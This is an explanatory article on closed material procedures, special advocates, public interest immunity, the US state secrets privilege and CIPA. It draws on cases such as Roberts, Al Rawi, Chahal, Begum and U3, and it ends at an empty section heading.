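# Closed material procedures, special advocates and classified-evidence statutes, and their use in AI disputes between states

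## Why courts hear evidence that one side may not see

In an ordinary trial, the judge decides on evidence that both sides have seen (open material). Governments sometimes hold evidence that they will not show the other side, usually because it would expose a source or a way of gathering intelligence, and several countries have special rules for such cases. The United Kingdom mainly uses the closed material procedure (CMP), which lets a court rely on evidence that the judge and the government see but the other party and its own lawyers do not (closed material). In the United States, the main statute is the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA), which governs classified information in federal criminal cases. Agreements between states on artificial intelligence raise the same problem, because proof that a state has broken one may come from spying, or from private tests that lose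 their value once the accused state has seen them.

Harry Roberts's application for parole is a useful example, partly because it did not involve national security. *Roberts v Parole Board* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, sets out the facts. Roberts was serving a life sentence for murdering three police officers in 1966. His minimum term of 30 years ended in 1996, and after that only the risk he posed to the public could justify keeping him in prison. By the autumn of 2001 he was in an open prison, and the reports before the Parole Board, the body that decides on release, all recommended letting him out. On 2 October 2001 the authorities moved him back to a closed prison. The Home Secretary later sent the Board further evidence against him but refused to show it to Roberts or his lawyers, saying that disclosure would endanger the source. The Independent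 tentatively linked the evidence to police intelligence from his day-release work at an animal sanctuary. Lord Bingham, one of the five judges, described the stakes as the safety and perhaps the life of a witness, against the real possibility that Roberts would stay in prison until he died.

### Four answers and their costs

One answer is to disclose the evidence and accept the danger to the source, which may remain even if the source's name is taken off the report. Lord Bingham observed that if Roberts guessed the allegation correctly, he might well have worked out who made it.

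Alternatively, the government can drop the case. Here that meant withdrawing the secret evidence and any objection based on it, and if the evidence was true, the Board might then have released a dangerous man. When the government is the defendant, it has to pay the claimant if it gives up. Six former Guantanamo detainees sued the British security services and several departments for complicity in their detention and alleged mistreatment, and the government settled in 2010. The terms were confidential, but *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* (Tomkins, 2014) puts the total at £20 million plus legal expenses.

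A court can also exclude the evidence for both sides and decide the case without it. Neither party can then surprise the other, but the judge has only part of the facts and may get the answer wrong. This harms whichever side needed the evidence, sometimes the government and sometimes the person suing it.

The remaining option is to show the evidence to the judge but not to the other party. This protects the source and gives the judge a fuller record, but the excluded party cannot correct a mistaken or malicious report. As Lord Bingham put it, quoting an earlier judge, Lord Mustill, "what he does not know he cannot answer". The Parole Board chose this course for Roberts, and softened it with a special advocate. This is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of a case but is not that person's lawyer. Lord Bingham dissented, but the law lords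 allowed the procedure by three votes to two, according to *parole board can use terrorism powers say law lords*, from the London solicitors' association LCCSA.

### Exclusion: public interest immunity and state secrets

The older British approach is to exclude the evidence, under a rule now known as public interest immunity (PII). After a submarine sank on trials and 99 men died, relatives sued the manufacturers, and the Admiralty refused to release the plans. The House of Lords held in *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942) that courts had to accept a minister's certificate that documents should be withheld. It gave that decision to judges in *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), and they have since weighed the harm of disclosure against the harm that secrecy would do to the administration of justice.

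In a modern claim, government lawyers pick out the relevant documents, and officials ask whether disclosure would carry a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest. A minister then weighs that harm against the injustice of withholding the document and signs a certificate if secrecy seems better. The judge makes the final decision and may read the documents ex parte, that is, without the other side present. Disclosure can also be limited, for example to a redacted copy, a summary, or inspection under a promise of confidentiality. If the judge orders disclosure, the government must hand the document over or concede the point it relates to. If the judge upholds the claim, nobody, including the government, may rely on the document.

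The Guantanamo litigation put this system under strain. The parties in *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011) had settled, but the UK Supreme Court still decided the point of principle. The government had estimated that there might be 250,000 relevant documents, that PII might arise for 140,000 of them, and that sorting them could take three years. It wanted a CMP instead. Its counsel, Jonathan Crow, argued that excluding documents keeps relevant evidence from the judge, while the government still knows what they contain and can use that knowledge to prepare. He could also point to *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), in which a police informer sued for payment for his information. The Court of Appeal struck out the claim without a trial because a fair one would have required the police to disclose material that had to stay secret.

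Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, was not persuaded, because he thought cases like *Carnduff* were rare and a CMP would not save any time. More importantly, PII leaves the parties level because neither can use an excluded document, whereas in a CMP one side wins or loses on evidence that only the other side has read. He called the closed procedure "the very antithesis" of PII. He also saw an imbalance in who could ask for it, because the government knows whether its secret documents help its case and the claimant cannot know. All the justices agreed that only Parliament could replace PII with a CMP, as the UK Supreme Court's official summary of *Al Rawi* (2011) confirms.

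The American counterpart of PII is the state secrets privilege, which operates mainly in civil cases. *The State Secrets Privilege and Other Limits on Litigation Involving Classified Information* (Liu, 2009) traces its modern form to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret electronic equipment, and their widows wanted the Air Force's accident report. The US Supreme Court set out a two-step test. First, the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. Second, the court must be satisfied that disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security, if possible without forcing anyone to reveal the secret. In *Reynolds*, the Court relied largely on the Air Force's own account of what the report contained.

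The privilege is harsher than PII in one respect, because once the court accepts the claim, no degree of need on the other side can outweigh it. Need matters only earlier, when the judge decides how closely to examine the claim. Once the evidence is excluded, the case continues without it if it can, but often it cannot. Khaled El-Masri alleged that he had been taken unlawfully to a secret CIA detention site, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his suit because any attempt to prove or disprove his allegations would have exposed how the agency worked. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), the FBI said it had a lawful reason for rejecting a job applicant but could not reveal it because it was secret, and the court ended the suit. Tomkins suggests that many claims of this kind would have gone further in British and European courts.

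Excluding secret evidence can even leave both sides without a remedy. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted about $1.35 billion back. The contractors replied that the government had failed to share what it already knew about building such aircraft, but trying that defence would have exposed other secret programmes. The US Supreme Court thought it unjust to hear the claim while barring the defence, so it granted neither side relief, and each kept the money it held when the contractors sued. Justice Scalia added that future contractors could bargain with this outcome in mind, for instance over the timing of payments.

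### *Chahal* and the move to closed hearings in Britain

British closed hearings began in immigration law. Karamjit Singh Chahal, an Indian citizen and a leading figure among Sikhs in Britain, had lived there since 1971. In August 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport him on national security grounds, alleging that he directed support for terrorism in Punjab, which he denied. He went to prison to await removal. Such cases carried no right of appeal, so Chahal could only go before an advisory panel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Chahal v. The United Kingdom* (1996) describes the panel's procedure. A Court of Appeal judge chaired the panel, and its members saw the secret evidence. Chahal received an outline of the allegations, but not the sources or the evidence. He could speak and call witnesses but could not have a lawyer. The panel advised the Home Secretary in confidence, and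 the Home Secretary was free to ignore its advice.

The judges in Strasbourg held that the panel was not a "court" under Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles anyone in detention to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. They objected that Chahal had no lawyer before it and was given only an outline of the case against him, and that the panel could neither decide anything nor publish its advice. For much the same reasons, they found that the panel was not an effective remedy. Chahal was released an hour after the ruling, after more than six years in prison, the civil liberties group Statewatch reported in *UK: Howard's way blocked*.

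In its ruling, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that secret evidence may be unavoidable where national security is at stake, but pointed to Canada as proof that a state could protect its sources and still give the individual a substantial measure of fairness. Human rights groups had told the court that a Canadian judge heard all the evidence, the person concerned received a summary, and a security-cleared lawyer cross-examined the government's witnesses in that person's absence. The British Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), with closed material and special advocates. The British model therefore came indirectly from organisations that had intervened against the government. It may also have rested on a misreading of the Canadian system. Tomkins cites the legal scholar David Jenkins, who argued that the Strasbourg judges understood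 that system only superficially and overlooked its persistent problems of fairness.

SIAC had ruled on only three cases with closed evidence before September 2001, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in *The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) explained*. The use of closed evidence then spread. A 2009 report by the law reform group JUSTICE found it in asset-freezing applications, employment tribunals and planning tribunals. By 2010 a parliamentary committee had counted 21 kinds of proceedings whose rules allowed special advocates, 14 of which had used them. After *Al Rawi*, Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which made CMPs available in civil litigation generally but not in criminal trials.

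### Graymail and the American statute

In the United States, if the accused reasonably shows that secret information is necessary to the defence, the government must produce it or abandon the prosecution. A defendant who already knows secrets, or who can ask for them, can therefore propose to bring up classified matters with only a slight connection to the charges, in the hope that the government will drop the case to keep them out of open court. Lawyers call this *graymail*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) gives it as one of the two concerns behind the statute. The other was that courts might wrongly keep classified information from defendants who had a right to it.

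CIPA deals with both mainly by requiring disputes over classified information to be settled before it comes out in open court. The accused must give notice of any classified information they expect to reveal, and the judge rules on it in advance, so the government learns which secrets the prosecution would expose while it can still withdraw. The judge may approve a substitution, which replaces the classified item with an unclassified summary or an admission of facts. If no substitution is good enough and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge must forbid the disclosure and will normally dismiss the charges. The judge looks at whether the information matters to the defence, so a bluffing defendant and an honest one go through the same process.

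### Relying on secrets and defending with them

Judges read secret documents in private under both CMPs and CIPA, but in a CMP the government relies on the secret to make its case. SIAC may uphold a deportation because of an informer's report that the person has never seen, and if the report is wrong, that person bears the consequences. Under CIPA, the accused typically wants to obtain or use the secret. If it cannot be disclosed and no substitution is adequate, the prosecution bears the loss. CIPA does not in principle let a prosecutor convict someone on evidence hidden from them. Liu notes that none of its provisions authorises a court to exclude a defendant from any part of a trial on national security grounds, and the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution separately gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them.

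Some cases fall near the boundary. American judges can decide ex parte how much of a classified document the defence will receive, and they can allow the accused's own lawyer, if security-cleared, to read material that the client may not. In *United States v. Bell* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted a defendant's exclusion from testimony about a profile for spotting hijackers. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a proposal to keep classified evidence from a jury unless the defendant has received it, which suggests that someone in Congress thought the existing text was unclear on this point.

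Some of the contrast between Britain and the United States comes from the type of case rather than the country. SIAC hears immigration and citizenship appeals and the 2013 Act covers civil claims, so neither lets a British prosecutor use closed material to secure a conviction. CIPA does not apply to civil cases. When an American sues the government over a secret programme, neither CIPA nor a CMP is available, and the court can apply only the state secrets privilege.

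## How a UK closed case runs, from the secret file to the closed judgment

People whom the British government wants to deport, exclude or strip of citizenship on secret evidence can appeal to SIAC. *The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) Rules 2003* set out its procedure, and Judiciary UK, the judges' official website, publishes a consolidated text. Ministers amended the Rules in 2015, 2018 and 2022, mostly to deal with bail, onward appeals and new kinds of case. *The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) (Amendment) Rules 2023* did not change rules 34 to 38, which cover special advocates and closed material. The law reporting body ICLR still listed the 2003 Rules as current in January 2026.

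### From the decision to the exchange of evidence

The UK Supreme Court's *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) describes one appeal against the loss of British citizenship. U3, whose name the courts keep secret, was a British citizen who lived with her husband and three children in Syria between 2014 and 2017, in territory held by the Islamic State group (ISIL). In April 2017 the Home Secretary decided to take away her citizenship, on advice from the Security Service (MI5) and Home Office officials. The notice of the decision said that U3 had travelled to Syria and was aligned with ISIL, and that her return would be a risk to national security. The Home Secretary also certified that the decision relied partly on information too sensitive to publish. Because of that certificate, the appeal went to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) instead of the ordinary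 immigration tribunal.

Under rule 8, the appellant then has five working days to appeal from immigration detention, ten from elsewhere in the UK and 28 days from abroad, though SIAC can extend these limits if special circumstances would make it unjust not to. Rule 9 requires the appellant to give grounds and reasons, even though they have seen only the notice of the decision and whatever reasons came with it. SIAC then holds a directions hearing under rule 9A and sets a timetable.

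If the Home Secretary opposes the appeal, rule 10 requires them to provide a statement of the evidence against the appellant, along with any material they know of that weakens the government's case or supports the appellant's. In practice the statement has an open part, which the appellant receives, and a closed part, which goes only to SIAC and the special advocate.

An appellant can serve evidence of their own. U3, for example, said that her husband had abused and controlled her and that she had never supported ISIL. Once the appellant has done so, rule 10A also requires the Home Secretary to make a reasonable search for exculpatory material, file whatever it produces and tell the appellant how far the search went. Whether a search is reasonable depends on factors such as the number of documents, the cost of retrieving them and their likely importance. If a full description of the search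 would reveal something sensitive, only the special advocate receives it. The duty to search does not arise if the appellant offers no evidence, perhaps because the open case is too vague to answer.

The appellant and the special advocate can both ask SIAC to order the government to provide more information. They must show that the information is necessary for deciding the appeal and that the government can provide it without disproportionate cost, time or effort. The government's duty to file exculpatory material lasts until SIAC decides the case.

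### The argument over what can be moved into the open

Rule 34 requires the Home Secretary to notify the Attorney General, or the equivalent law officer in Scotland or Northern Ireland, who may then appoint a special advocate. The appointment is discretionary, but rule 37 forbids the Home Secretary from relying on closed material until a special advocate is in place. Once the special advocate has received that material, they need SIAC's permission to discuss the case with the appellant.

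The Home Secretary must supply the closed material with reasons for withholding it and, where possible, a version the appellant can safely read. They may black out parts even of the special advocate's copy. SIAC then receives the full text with an explanation and rules on what may stay hidden.

The special advocate checks the file for material that could safely be disclosed. If they do not object to the secrecy, they have 14 days to say so. Otherwise, the special advocate and the government can exchange written arguments, and they must draw up a schedule listing each disputed item, both sides' brief reasons and any proposals for resolving the dispute. SIAC normally holds a hearing on these disputes without the appellant or the appellant's lawyers.

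Rule 38 obliges SIAC to uphold the Home Secretary's objection to disclosing an item whenever disclosure would be contrary to the public interest. Rule 4 defines this widely enough to cover harm to national security, international relations or the fight against crime. Unlike a judge deciding a public interest immunity (PII) claim, SIAC does not weigh such harm against the needs of justice, so the special advocate cannot win by showing that the appellant badly needs the item. The useful arguments are therefore practical, for instance that the information is already public or that different wording would hide the source.

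When SIAC upholds an objection, it must consider ordering a gist for the appellant, which again must not contain anything harmful. The Court of Appeal held in 2011 that people appealing against deportation or exclusion get the fairness the Rules provide, "neither more nor less" (Inner Temple Library, *IR (Sri Lanka) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2011). They are therefore not guaranteed a minimum gist.

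### When SIAC rejects an objection

Even if SIAC overrules an objection or orders a summary, the Home Secretary can refuse to hand anything over. Rule 38(9) then lets SIAC impose a consequence that depends on whom the item helps. Suppose the closed file contains an informer's report that the appellant met a terrorist recruiter, and SIAC decides the appellant could safely see the report. If the Home Secretary still refuses to disclose it, SIAC can bar the government from relying on it.

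If the item is a phone record suggesting that the appellant was in another country on the day of the meeting, barring the Home Secretary from relying on it would be pointless, because it helps the appellant. SIAC can instead stop the government from alleging the meeting, or tell it to concede that the appellant was not there. The Home Secretary can also withdraw the decision under appeal, which ends the case under rule 11A.

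These consequences apply only to items that SIAC thinks the appellant could safely see, or to summaries it has ordered. If SIAC agrees that an informer's report is too sensitive to disclose, the Home Secretary can withhold it from the appellant and still rely on it in the appeal, whereas under PII neither side could have used it.

### The hearings and the two judgments

Rule 43 requires SIAC to exclude the appellant and the appellant's lawyers from any part of the hearing where it considers this necessary to protect sensitive information. Both sides can call evidence and cross-examine witnesses in the open part, while the special advocate does this in the appellant's interests in the closed part. Rule 44 lets SIAC receive evidence that would be inadmissible in an ordinary court.

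Afterwards, SIAC gives its decision in one or two judgments. Under rule 47, both parties receive the open judgment, which includes as much of the reasoning as SIAC can safely disclose. If some of the reasoning has to stay secret, SIAC also sends a closed judgment with the full reasons to the Home Secretary and the special advocate. The special advocate may argue that passages from the closed judgment belong in the open one. Before SIAC releases the open judgment, rule 48 gives the Home Secretary five working days to ask for changes on secrecy grounds.

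In U3's case, the open and closed evidence conflicted on an important question. SIAC thought her own evidence strongly supported her claim that she soon lost faith in ISIL and stayed only because she could not get out. But parts of the closed evidence gave the Home Secretary proper grounds for doubting this. SIAC also found closed evidence that could suggest she was aligned with ISIL when she crossed from Turkey into Syria, alongside open evidence such as her social media posts. It dismissed her appeal in March 2022. U3 can learn from the Supreme Court's account on which points the secret evidence counted against her, but not what that evidence was.

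The 2023 amendments added a procedure in which the Home Secretary is the only party. The Home Secretary can sometimes remove a person's citizenship without telling them, for instance on national security grounds, but must ask SIAC to consider the decision. SIAC decides the application on paper, without a hearing, normally within 14 days.

### How much of the underlying file the special advocate sees

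Ministers usually decide from a report in which officials summarise the intelligence. A special advocate who receives only that report can check whether the minister's decision follows from it, but not whether the report is accurate. Three judges in the High Court considered this problem in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2015). The cases concerned Habib Ignaoua, whom the Home Secretary had excluded from the UK in 2009, and several people to whom she had refused citizenship.

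These cases were reviews, which are more limited than appeals. SIAC decides them on judicial review principles, asking whether a decision was lawful and rational, not whether it was right. The duties under rules 10 and 10A to file and search for exculpatory material do not apply, and rule 10B requires only that the government file its evidence and "material relevant to the issues".

SIAC had ordered the Home Secretary to disclose, in the closed proceedings, all relevant material available to the report's author. Her counsel, Steven Kovats, argued that the report was enough when combined with the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to give the court a full and accurate account of how they reached a decision. He also argued that finding, assessing and redacting documents to comply with the order would be disproportionately burdensome.

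The court chose a middle course. Sir Brian Leveson, who gave the main judgment, pointed out that a claimant in ordinary judicial review can say where the government's account is wrong or incomplete. In a closed case the claimant does not know that account, and the special advocate may be unable to ask them about it. Nobody could test whether the report was rational without the material on which its author relied. The special advocate must therefore receive whatever the author used to establish facts or reach conclusions, but the Home Secretary does not have to search every source the author could have consulted.

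This leaves a gap, because a report can also be wrong if its author overlooked a document. The special advocate will see such a document only if the government recognises that it helps the other side and discloses it under the duty of candour. Kovats had objected that wider disclosure could serve only to let special advocates check compliance with that duty, but without such a check the court has to trust the government to notice its own omissions.

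The court was more lenient about old decisions. If officials re-examine one, they may justify it with any material that existed when the decision was made, even if nobody relied on it at the time. Leveson acknowledged the criticism that this permits justification after the event. He thought the claimants lost nothing by it, because if they won, the Home Secretary would decide again using the same material.

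### How closely SIAC examines the minister's judgment

Seeing the evidence is of limited use to SIAC if it cannot act on its own assessment of that evidence. Parliament originally required SIAC to allow an appeal if it thought the Home Secretary should have exercised a discretion differently, but repealed that provision from April 2003. The UK Supreme Court examined SIAC's remaining powers in *R (Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021). Shamima Begum had lost her British citizenship and was detained in Syria. The Court of Appeal had held that SIAC must decide for itself, on all the evidence, whether the Home Secretary's decision was justified.

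The Supreme Court disagreed. On national security, SIAC may ask whether the Home Secretary acted unreasonably, ignored something important or made findings that no evidence supports, but it may not replace the Home Secretary's assessment with its own. SIAC decides for itself, however, whether a decision would leave someone stateless or breach their human rights.

U3 tried to limit the effect of this ruling by arguing that SIAC should at least decide the main facts behind the assessment on the balance of probabilities, including whether she had been aligned with ISIL. The Court of Appeal had partly agreed, saying that SIAC would have to allow her appeal if it found on the balance of probabilities that she had never been to Syria. In May 2025 the UK Supreme Court rejected both U3's argument and the Court of Appeal's narrower position.

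Lord Reed, with whom the other four justices agreed, explained that a risk is a possibility and can justify action without being probable. He used an example from a 1996 case. In 1940, five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft would not have proved that enemy bombers were coming, but they could have justified an air-raid warning. Similarly, the Home Secretary could win even if SIAC thought it more likely than not that U3 had never been in Syria. If U3's presence there was critical to the decision, the Home Secretary would lose only if there was no real possibility that she had been there.

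He also gave two reasons for attaching "very considerable weight" to the Home Secretary's view. Serving intelligence officers can assess the reliability of a secret source better than judges can, because they know things like an informant's record and motives. Ministers, unlike judges, answer to Parliament and the voters for public safety.

This makes the special advocate's task harder. Persuading SIAC that an informer's report is probably wrong may not be enough, because such a report can still contribute to a rational assessment of risk. But SIAC does take the report's weakness into account when it considers whether the evidence as a whole supports the decision.

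The appeal does give U3 some things that ordinary judicial review would not. SIAC can hear evidence that the Home Secretary never had, including the appellant's own, and officials must update their assessment as the case proceeds. The Supreme Court found that SIAC was wrong to judge the citizenship decision only as of the date it was made, though the error did not affect the result.

U3's lawyers also argued that SIAC no longer met European human rights standards. In *IR v United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights had approved SIAC's procedure partly because SIAC "forms its own, independent view" of whether the Home Secretary reached the correct decision. The lawyers said this was no longer true after *Begum*. The Supreme Court replied that SIAC could still scrutinise the evidence rigorously and reject an assessment that the evidence did not reasonably support. SIAC has disagreed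 with ministers in the past, and in another 2014 ruling the European Court noted that it had refused to accept that one applicant was a danger. But deciding whether a minister's view is reasonable is a more limited task than forming an independent one, so the 2014 description seems to fit SIAC's present role on national security only loosely.

### Civil claims: *Al Rawi* and the 2013 Act

The Special Immigration Appeals Commission had statutory authority to use closed material procedures (CMPs), but courts hearing ordinary civil claims did not. In *Al Rawi*, the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not order a CMP for any part of a trial for damages and left it to Parliament to provide that authority. According to the Law Gazette's *Closed material*, Lord Mance, Lord Clarke and Lady Hale dissented from this ruling, although they did not think that courts could replace public interest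 immunity altogether. *Closed material procedure*, by the legal blogger ObiterJ (2011), noted that the court left open whether the parties could agree to a CMP.

Parliament provided the power in the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, which covers civil cases in the higher courts and works in two stages. Under section 6, the court first decides whether to make a declaration, which opens the case to applications to use closed material. Any party can ask for a declaration, a minister can ask without being a party, and the court can also act on its own initiative. It has to find that two conditions are met:

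- A party would have to disclose material that would damage national security. This condition can still be met if the party could avoid disclosure by claiming PII or by choosing not to rely on the material.
- A declaration is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice in the case.

Before a minister applies, they must have considered claiming PII instead, but the Act does not require them to try it.

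The second stage, under section 8, concerns particular documents. The government, or whichever party holds the material, asks for permission to withhold it from everyone except the court, the special advocate and, where relevant, the minister. The court considers the request without the other parties or their lawyers present. It must grant permission if disclosure would damage national security, and it must then consider ordering a summary. If it refuses permission and the party still withholds the document, the court, like SIAC, can bar the party from relying on it or require a concession. Harm to international relations is enough to keep material closed in SIAC, but under the Act it counts only if disclosure would also damage national security.

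Section 7 requires the court to keep its declaration under review and to revoke it if it no longer serves the fair and effective administration of justice. The court must also carry out a formal review once pre-trial disclosure is complete. This timing is useful because the government can obtain a declaration using only some of its secret documents, whereas at the review the court must consider everything put before it so far. Since February 2025, a modified version of the scheme has also applied to some public procurement disputes.

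### How often courts use the 2013 Act

The Act requires annual figures, which do not include SIAC cases. The table uses two editions of the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure*. The February 2026 edition covers the year to 24 June 2024, and the June 2026 edition covers the following year.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for a declaration | 38 | 13 |
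| Declarations made | 28 | 16 |
| Declarations revoked | 0 | 0 |
| Final judgments on the application for a CMP: closed | 1 | 3 |
| Final judgments on the application for a CMP: open | 2 | 3 |
| Final judgments on the claim itself: closed | 2 | 5 |
| Final judgments on the claim itself: open | 3 | 6 |

Declarations exceeded applications in the second year because courts were also dealing with earlier applications. A court may give both an open and a closed judgment in the same case, so the 11 judgments on the claims themselves in 2024-25 came from eight cases.

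All 51 applications over the two years came from ministers or the police. The ministry lists two as coming from someone other than the Secretary of State, but one applicant was a Cabinet Office minister and the other was the Police Service of Northern Ireland. Claimants occasionally apply. In 2021 a solicitor for the claimants in a case about alleged loyalist arms imports asked for a declaration and obtained it the same day. But the overall pattern fits the imbalance Lord Dyson foresaw in *Al Rawi*.

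Applications under the Act now mostly concern subjects other than the mistreatment claims that led to it. Of the 13 applications in 2024-25, 11 arose from disputes about relocating Afghans to Britain or granting leave to their families. The other two arose from a company's challenge to a government order under national security investment law and from a claim for damages.

The time involved varies greatly. In the company's case, the court made a declaration four days after the application. In two linked claims for wrongful arrest in Northern Ireland, the police applied in January 2016 and the court did not give its closed judgment until April 2025. It dismissed the claims in an open judgment the following month.

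The absence of revocations is hard to interpret. Judges may have chosen suitable cases from the start, or the section 7 review may rarely change their minds.

### Whether public interest immunity would be enough

The government argued that without CMPs some claims could not be tried at all, and that it would have to settle others without a court testing whether they were true. The Guantanamo settlement is its obvious example of claims settled this way.

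Claims that cannot be tried are a problem for claimants as well. If all the reasons for excluding someone from the country are secret and PII removes them from the case, the claimant has nothing to attack. In Ignaoua's earlier litigation, Lord Justice Richards in the Court of Appeal referred to the "impossibility or the improbability" of winning such a judicial review without a CMP, a remark the High Court quoted in 2015. Mr Justice Ouseley, another judge in that litigation, concluded that the closed procedure "advances rather than restricts judicial oversight" of the government.

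Defenders of public interest immunity (PII) reply that it is more flexible than this, because the judge can order partial disclosure and the trial can often continue with the evidence both sides are allowed to use. The majority in *Al Rawi* saw no compelling reason to replace PII.

The reply is more convincing for some claims than for others. A former detainee who sues over mistreatment can give evidence about what happened, so a court can still hear the claim if PII removes the secret files. The government may then be unable to defend itself properly, but it can protect some documents and disclose others. But someone refused citizenship on secret grounds is disputing reasons they have never seen. If PII excludes those reasons, the court has almost nothing to review, whereas a CMP at least allows a judge and a special advocate to examine them. The 2013 Act allows CMPs in both kinds of case.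 Because ministers need only consider PII before applying for a CMP, a court may never find out whether a redacted document or a summary would have been enough.

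## What a special advocate can do for a person they may not speak to

In a closed hearing, the special advocate is the only person arguing for the party who is not there. Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which covers closed material in civil claims, gives the advocate much the same powers as SIAC's rules do. In practice, the advocate tries to get as much closed material as possible disclosed to the excluded party, then challenges whatever stays closed.

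### Arguing for disclosure and challenging the closed case

Disclosure matters because the excluded party can answer anything that reaches them. Suppose the government has an informer's report that a man met a terrorist recruiter in Istanbul on 14 March. If the special advocate can show that the date is already public, or that a summary naming only the month would not expose the informer, the man can check his diary and look for a witness. The advocate can also argue about where the government must search its files, because it can only disclose documents it has found.

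If the report stays closed, the advocate can ask officials how the informer knew about the meeting, whether anyone else confirmed it, and whether there is an innocent explanation. The advocate can also put these points in writing. In October 2025 the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025), which makes the rules for the civil courts, approved a new rule on the special advocate's position statement. This statement sets out points that arise from the closed material, and the advocate must normally file it within 28 days of the court's decision to let the government withhold that material. Officials told the committee that the rule mostly formalised what advocates already did.

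A position statement may add to the excluded party's case but may not contradict it. Suppose the man has told the court he never met the recruiter, but the closed file contains good evidence that he did. The evidence also shows that he went only to ask the recruiter to send his cousin home. That account might be a better defence than a denial, but the advocate cannot put it forward because it contradicts what he has said. Nor can the advocate simply ask him whether he wants to change his story.

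### The ban on communication

Before the government serves the closed material, the special advocate can talk freely to the excluded party and their lawyers. After that, unless the court gives permission, Part 82 forbids the advocate to discuss the case with anyone except the court, the government side and people they must deal with for administrative purposes. The government can also agree to a message to the excluded party. The ban covers outside experts, so an advocate who doubts the translation of a phone call needs permission to ask an independent linguist about it.

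In the Istanbul case, the obvious question for the advocate to ask the man is where he was on 14 March. He might say that he was in hospital in Leeds all that week and produce the discharge letter, which would discredit the report. But he would also learn from the question that the government knows something about 14 March. If he did go to the meeting, and only one other person knew about it, he would then know who talked. The advocate cannot tell in advance whether he went.

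The advocate can still get information from the man in two ways, but neither is as good as asking him questions after reading the file. The advocate can take a long account of his life before opening the file, though at that stage neither of them knows which days matter. The man can also write to the advocate later, through his solicitor, and could send a diary covering several years. The advocate may acknowledge the letter but needs permission to say anything more, even that the page for March is missing.

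If the advocate asks the court for permission to put a question, the court must tell the government what the question is, and the government can object. The request therefore shows the government where the advocate thinks its case is weak. Since 2016 special advocates have also been able to send a proposed message directly to the government's lawyers for agreement, according to *Closed material procedure: government response* (2024), which answered an official review of the system. Part 82 now provides for this. The advocate avoids having to go to court, but the government still has to approve the message. The government has also accepted that there should be a confidential route for some communications, and said that formal court guidance should set out how it works.

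### Whether Canada's approach solves the problem

Canada has tried to make the ban less strict. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a procedure for removing foreigners on secret evidence, largely because nobody who had seen the evidence was there to argue for the person concerned. The judges pointed to an older Canadian practice in which lawyers for the committee overseeing the intelligence service could keep questioning the person after reading the secret file, taking care not to reveal its contents. The following year, Parliament introduced special advocates, who need a judge's permission to discuss the case once they have seen the file.

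On paper, the Canadian rule is close to the British one, since judges in both countries can permit contact. The rules differ mainly in how readily judges should permit it. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the new system and told judges to be generous, refusing only if ministers show a real rather than speculative risk that the contact would reveal something harmful. Canadian legislation also protects communications between the special advocate and the person concerned much as it protects those between a lawyer and client.

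Canada's approach helps when asking the question would not reveal the secret. If dozens of people saw the man in Istanbul, asking him about 14 March would not identify the informer, and a judge could allow it. But if the date points to one person, the judge has to refuse. The advocate could ask about the whole spring instead, but the man might leave out his hospital stay because he does not know that it matters. The approach should prevent some needless refusals, but it does not fix the main defect, because the most useful questions often reveal the most.

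### Who appoints, vets and supports special advocates

In March 2012 Martin Chamberlain, then a special advocate, compared closed procedures in the Daily Mail to Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K's written defence could address the charge only by luck. A Society of Conservative Lawyers publication recalls the article and distinguishes this unfairness, which is built into closed procedures, from the avoidable unfairness caused by failing to support special advocates. Chamberlain, now a High Court judge, dealt with a serious case of avoidable unfairness in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026), which he began with a short history of the role.

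The Attorney General appoints special advocates and is also the government's chief legal adviser. In 2001 Parliament allowed the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects whom the government could not deport. Because of the Attorney General's two roles, some of the detainees did not trust their special advocates, and a few refused to take part in their own appeals. In 2005 a House of Commons committee recommended letting excluded people nominate an advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers. The government agreed, and almost all excluded people now choose their own advocates.

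The choice of advocate is subject to what officials call a taint check. Before each appointment, the government side checks whether the advocate has read anything in earlier closed cases that they might accidentally reveal to the excluded party. The most experienced advocates may be the most likely to fail, because they have usually read the most files. If the government side objects, it must give reasons. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge who reviewed the system, thought the check need not be automatic, but the government insists on it even for first-time advocates.

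The Special Advocates' Support Office (SASO), set up in 2006, handles the advocates' correspondence and prepares and files their closed documents. Many advocates keep closed papers and secure laptops in safes at their chambers, the offices barristers share, and SASO staff deliver and collect the material. SASO belongs to the Government Legal Department (GLD), whose other lawyers defend ministers in the same cases. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court accepted that an internal barrier separated SASO from those lawyers.

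Similar lawyers have different roles in other systems. The US removal court for suspected terrorists has a security-cleared special attorney, drawn from a panel that a judge designates. Counsel to a tribunal takes directions from the tribunal. In Apple's dispute with the Home Secretary, decided by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), that lawyer also argued in the interests of the parties excluded from the closed hearing.

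### Evidence on whether special advocates help

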